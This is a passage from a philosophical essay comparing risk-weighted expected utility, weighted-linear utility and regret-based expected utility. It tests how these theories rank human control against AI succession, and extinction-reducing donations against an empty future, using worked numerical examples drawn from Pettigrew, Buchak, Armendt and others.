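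The reversal can come long before that point. Take the two-lottery model with a 10% chance of a suffering-filled future under AI succession and none under human control, and suppose that another civilisation is equally likely to have a great future or a suffering-filled one. With r(x) = x², the scores are:

| Future on Earth | Nothing elsewhere | Even chance of 100 or −100 elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
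| Human control | 16.2 | −23.9 |
| AI succession | 12.4 | −20.9 |
| Empty for certain | 0 | −50 |

Including the distant civilisation lowers every score and moves AI succession from second place to first. When Earth is alone, human control rules out a total below zero. With the other civilisation included, a total below zero is a serious possibility under either human control or AI succession, so avoiding the danger on Earth provides less safety.

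This example assumes that the value elsewhere is very uncertain. If that value instead follows a bell curve centred on zero, the ranking changes once the standard deviation exceeds about 47, roughly half the difference in value between an empty future and a great one. If the chances of extreme totals fall off exponentially on both sides, which makes extremes more common than under a bell curve, a standard deviation above about 230 is enough for AI succession to rank higher under every risk function.

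Pettigrew's result is even more fragile. His cautious donor gives almost no weight to the great future because the risk function is almost flat at a probability of one in 100,000. If there is also a small independent chance of an equally great future elsewhere, the total value already has some chance of reaching that level, and the extra chance from Earth is added where the function is steeper. On his figures, the Happy Future Fund ranks above the Quiet End Foundation at k = 1.5 if the chance of a great future elsewhere is above about one in 14,000. The threshold is about 0.9% at k = 2 and about 5.5% at Buchak's tentative limit. A person who thinks other civilisations may well flourish can therefore accept the rule and Pettigrew's numbers for Earth but still reject his conclusion.

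The effect requires the fates of different civilisations to be independent of one another. But intelligent species may generally end in tyranny, or conscious machines may suffer wherever anybody builds them. If every civilisation shared one fate, the rest of the universe would multiply the stakes without changing the ranking. Some of our uncertainty about other civilisations probably concerns shared factors like these, but it is hard to believe that all of it does.

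Many people will think it absurd that a decision about who should run this planet could depend on what happens in other galaxies. They can leave other galaxies out if they care only about Earth's future, but a total utilitarian can't. Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, see a general tension between REU's motivation, which comes from small, self-contained problems such as the Allais choices, and its nature as a theory about whole worlds. They find that the model in Buchak's book is risk-seeking on one natural way of setting up the Allais gambles at that scale. Defenders who include everything may dilute the caution they wanted to represent, and those who leave things out need a reason for where they stop.

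### Would another theory of caution give the same result?

REU gives each person one risk function for all their choices. In *On Risk and Rationality*, Armendt questions this by comparing two gambles with the same chances. One is on winning or losing 10 units of utility, where 10 units is something like an unexpected $100. The other is on winning or losing a billion units, where the loss is something like slow death by torture. REU requires the same attitude to both, but Armendt doubts that it would be irrational to be more cautious about the second. He reports that Buchak responds by asking what could explain different norms for different domains when people can compare gambles across them.

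People learn how cautious they are from choices about birds, money or careers, and then apply the answer to the whole future. If it is reasonable for attitudes to risk to change with the stakes, someone with k = 1.5 for birds could be far more cautious about AI succession, or less cautious, so this doesn't favour either side.

Bottomley and Williamson (2023), in *Rational risk-aversion*, argue that no existing normative theory handles risk adequately, because expected utility prohibits reasonable preferences and theories such as Buchak's have faults of their own. Their alternative is weighted-linear utility. In this theory an outcome's weight depends on how good the outcome is, instead of on its rank. If w is the weighting function, an option scores

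(p₁w₁u₁ + … + pₙwₙuₙ) / (p₁w₁ + … + pₙwₙ)

A cautious person gives worse outcomes larger values of w. The theory allows the difference that Armendt describes because w can fall steeply over large stakes and be almost flat over small ones.

The rule treats Pettigrew's donor very differently. The chance of a great future still counts in direct proportion, multiplied by a fixed w. In his model a great future is a hundred times as likely as a suffering-filled one, so the rule favors extinction only if the suffering-filled future's w is more than about a hundred times the great future's. Someone with a ratio of 100 would prefer the certainty of an empty future to a 98.9% chance of a great future and a 1.1% chance of a suffering-filled one. If the chances were 99.5% and 0.5%, that preference would require a ratio of about 200. With a ratio of five, similar to Buchak's limit, the rule strongly favors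 the Happy Future Fund.

A person can't get the ratio to a hundred by shrinking the weight of the great future alone, because the theory has to rank an option higher when one of its outcomes improves. If an option is almost certain to end in vast suffering and has a tiny chance of an empty future, replacing the empty future with a great one must raise its score. On Pettigrew's scale, this happens only if the great future's w is at least half that of the empty one. So for the ratio to reach a hundred, the suffering-filled future needs a w at least 50 times that of the empty future. The conclusion then has to rest on extreme fear of the worst case, whereas under REU it rested mostly on neglect of an unlikely best case.

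Weighted-linear utility also removes an oddity in the donor's choice. At k = 1.4, REU ranks certain extinction above the status quo, yet favours a donation to the Happy Future Fund that makes extinction slightly less likely. The status quo is equivalent to the prospect after donating, mixed with a small extra chance of extinction. Under weighted-linear utility, a mixture of two prospects always scores between them, so anyone who prefers the status quo to certain extinction must also prefer the donation to the status quo.

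The choice about AI succession depends less on which theory one uses, because the probabilities in the two-lottery model are large. One assignment sets w at 3 for the suffering-filled future, 1 for the empty and modest futures, and 0.6 for the great future, so the highest w is five times the lowest. With these values, a 10% danger under AI succession and none under human control, human control scores 27.3 and AI succession 4.3. A cautious case for human control therefore does not require REU, though it still depends on the danger being larger under AI succession.

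Others would keep expected utility and add regret to the outcomes, as some do with the Allais choices. In the discussion below *Longtermism risk and extinction*, alejandro extends this reply to Sheila. If seeing nothing at Leighton Moss brings regret as bad as missing more than two species, she also maximises expected utility by going to Shapwick Heath. Pettigrew replied that one would have to take a particular theory of regret and look at the cases where it differs from Buchak's theory. In 2015 he had argued that expected utility can accommodate every preference Buchak's theory allows, provided the outcomes are described in enough detail.

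If someone redescribes the outcomes so that expected utility reproduces REU exactly, the donor's ranking stays the same, with extinction still first at k = 1.5. But the utilities no longer measure total happiness minus total suffering, because they now include something about the gamble itself. A total utilitarian can count that extra term only if somebody feels it. Suppose the donor would feel regret if the gift to the Happy Future Fund brought about the suffering-filled future. The gift raises the chance of that future by about one in a trillion and adds about a billion units of expected utility. To cancel the gain, the donor's regret would have to be about a hundred times as bad as a billion years of torment for 10 billion people.
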